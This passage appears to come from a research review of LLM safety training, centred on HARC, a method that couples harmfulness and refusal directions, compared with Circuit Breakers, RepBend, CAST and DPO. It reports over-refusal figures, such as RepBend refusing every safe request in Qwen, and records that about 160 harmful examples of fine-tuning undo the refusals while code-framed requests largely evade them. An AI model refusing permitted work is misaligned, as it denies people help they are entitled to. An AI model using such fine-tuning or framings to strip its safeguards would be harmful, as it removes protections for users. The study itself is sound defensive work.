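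A more careful change could raise the first number by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, affecting harm without affecting maths. Entangled updates therefore show what ordinary training tends to do, but they don't rule out selective edits. Kasliwal's selective weight edits increased refusals with fairly small losses elsewhere.

Repairs after harmful training suggest the same conclusion. In four models, removing the two largest directions of a harmful update restored refusal rates to between 76 and 100 per cent. However, these directions were specific to one update, and the repair was considerably weaker after longer training. When the training data mixed harmful examples with a useful task, the smallest repair that was enough to restore refusal kept 98 per cent of the improvement in predicting the task's text, but only 28 per cent of the improvement in how much the model's own answers overlapped with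 reference answers.

### Training both signals together

Zhou and colleagues suggested making models safer by strengthening the association between harm and refusal. *HARC*, short for "harmfulness and refusal coupling", turns a similar idea into a training method. For a harmful request, it measures

p_harm = cos(h_request, v_harm) and p_refuse = cos(h_template, v_refuse)

where h_request is the activation at the last token of the request, h_template is the activation at the template token after it, and the two v vectors are the harmfulness and refusal directions. The loss for harmful requests is

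max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_refuse)

If p_harm is 0.6 and p_refuse is 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4, so training raises the refusal signal and leaves the harm signal as it is. For harmless requests, the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_refuse), which pushes both signals to zero. A second pair of losses does the same for the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply, using directions computed from replies. This pair is meant for requests whose harm shows only in the reply.

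Despite its name, this loss has no term that makes one signal depend on the other. It would push on the refusal signal in exactly the same way if p_harm were 0 instead of 0.6. Training links the two signals by raising both on harmful examples and lowering both on harmless ones. The researchers accept that this coupling is indirect and emerges over many steps. They recompute the directions every 200 steps during training.

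The loss has two more terms. One trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests. The other, weighted ten times as heavily, penalises changes to the model's predictions on harmless replies. Training adjusts a small set of added parameters, about 1 per cent of the total in Llama-3.1-8B.

The method applies the coupling in the layers where the harm and refusal directions differ most from each other but each stays most similar between prompt and reply. These are layers 25 to 28 in Llama-3.1-8B and 21 to 24 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Other studies suggest that a model is already writing its refusal at that depth, so the method may strengthen the writing of the refusal as much as the decision to refuse.

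The paper's six baselines are the original model, training on refusals alone, DPO, Circuit Breakers, RepBend and CAST. Circuit Breakers and RepBend both train a model to change its activations for harmful content while preserving its activations for harmless content. CAST steers the model towards refusal while it runs, without training it.

The table's first measure is the average harmfulness, from 0 to 1, of replies to four kinds of manipulated request. The paper calls this a success rate, but its appendix defines it as a rescaled average of scores from 1 to 5. The refusal measure covers safe requests from XSTest, and capability is the average score on five benchmarks.

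| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: harmfulness | Safe requests refused | Capability | Qwen-2.5-7B: harmfulness | Safe requests refused | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.668 | 0.632 | 9.1% | 0.714 |
| Refusal training | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.647 | 0.257 | 33.9% | 0.630 |
| DPO | 0.067 | 48.8% | 0.645 | 0.324 | 16.5% | 0.703 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 0.666 | 0.509 | 5.7% | 0.701 |
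| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | 0.551 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.462 |
| CAST | 0.355 | 28.3% | 0.559 | 0.589 | 12.6% | 0.698 |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.670 | 0.133 | 2.6% | 0.717 |

HARC has the best overall balance in both models. Its advantage over Circuit Breakers is modest in Llama and large in Qwen, where the researchers had trouble getting Circuit Breakers to work even after changing its settings. Adding DPO after HARC lowered harmfulness to 0.015 in Llama but raised it from 0.133 to 0.260 in Qwen, so the two don't combine reliably.

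The gains also depend on the kind of request. In Llama, the harmfulness score fell from 0.655 to 0.010 for persuasive rewordings, but only from 0.350 to 0.290 for requests presented as code. The model shows almost no sign of detecting harm in the code requests, so strengthening the link between detection and refusal doesn't help much with them.

### Does coupling cause over-refusal?

Training refusal to follow harm detection more closely should increase over-refusal if detection is often wrong. For example, a model that mistakes a question about killing a Python process for a harmful request would refuse it more reliably. But if over-refusal happens mainly when models refuse requests they have correctly recognized as harmless, as Zhao's experiment suggests, this training should reduce it.

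*HARC* has results for two sizes of each model and for a second benchmark of harmless requests, CoCoNot:

| Model | XSTest refusals, before | After | CoCoNot refusals, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.9% | 3.5% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 9.1% | 2.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.8% | 6.5% | 2.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.4% | 3.5% | 2.7% | 14.8% |

Over-refusal mostly fell in the small models and rose in both large ones. The paper describes the large models' rates as close to the original, but that is hard to accept for Qwen, whose rate rose from 2.7 to 14.8 per cent. The large models rarely refused harmless requests to begin with, so they had less room to improve than the small models and more room to get worse.

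Even in the small models, coupling accounts for only part of the improvement. Training on refusals alone raised XSTest refusals in Llama to 23.9 per cent. Adding the penalty for changed predictions on harmless replies cut them to 6.5 per cent, already below the original model's rate, and the coupling losses then cut them to 3.5 per cent. In Qwen, the three figures were 33.9, 9.6 and 2.6 per cent. Coupling also roughly halved the harmfulness that remained after the first two steps. Coupling seems to make refusal more accurate in small models, provided that something else protects ordinary replies, but the evidence doesn't support the same claim for large models.

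### Harder to trick, still easy to retrain

HARC makes models harder to manipulate through prompts, but further training can still undo it. Training on about 160 harmful examples returned the HARC-trained Llama model to its original behaviour, and ordinary refusal training failed after roughly the same number. Circuit Breakers kept some of its protection until about 400. The researchers attribute the difference to how much each method changes. HARC adjusts a small part of the activations, which protects the model's other abilities but leaves less to undo. The RepBend model gave no harmful replies at any point in this test, but it also refused nearly everything.

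In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained only the neurons that consistently matter for handling harmful requests, which cut the harmfulness score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 65.5 to 2.0. They also reduced the damage from later fine-tuning by separating these neurons from those that support general abilities. Yang's results suggest that ordinary preference training does not concentrate its changes this way, so the separation probably has to be designed. Similarly, training recurrent models at random depths preserves refusal when they run fewer loops.

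Qi's constraint on the first tokens would be a natural addition to HARC, since it limits later training instead of trying to make refusal withstand it. But it works only while the company controls that training, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can train the model without the constraint.
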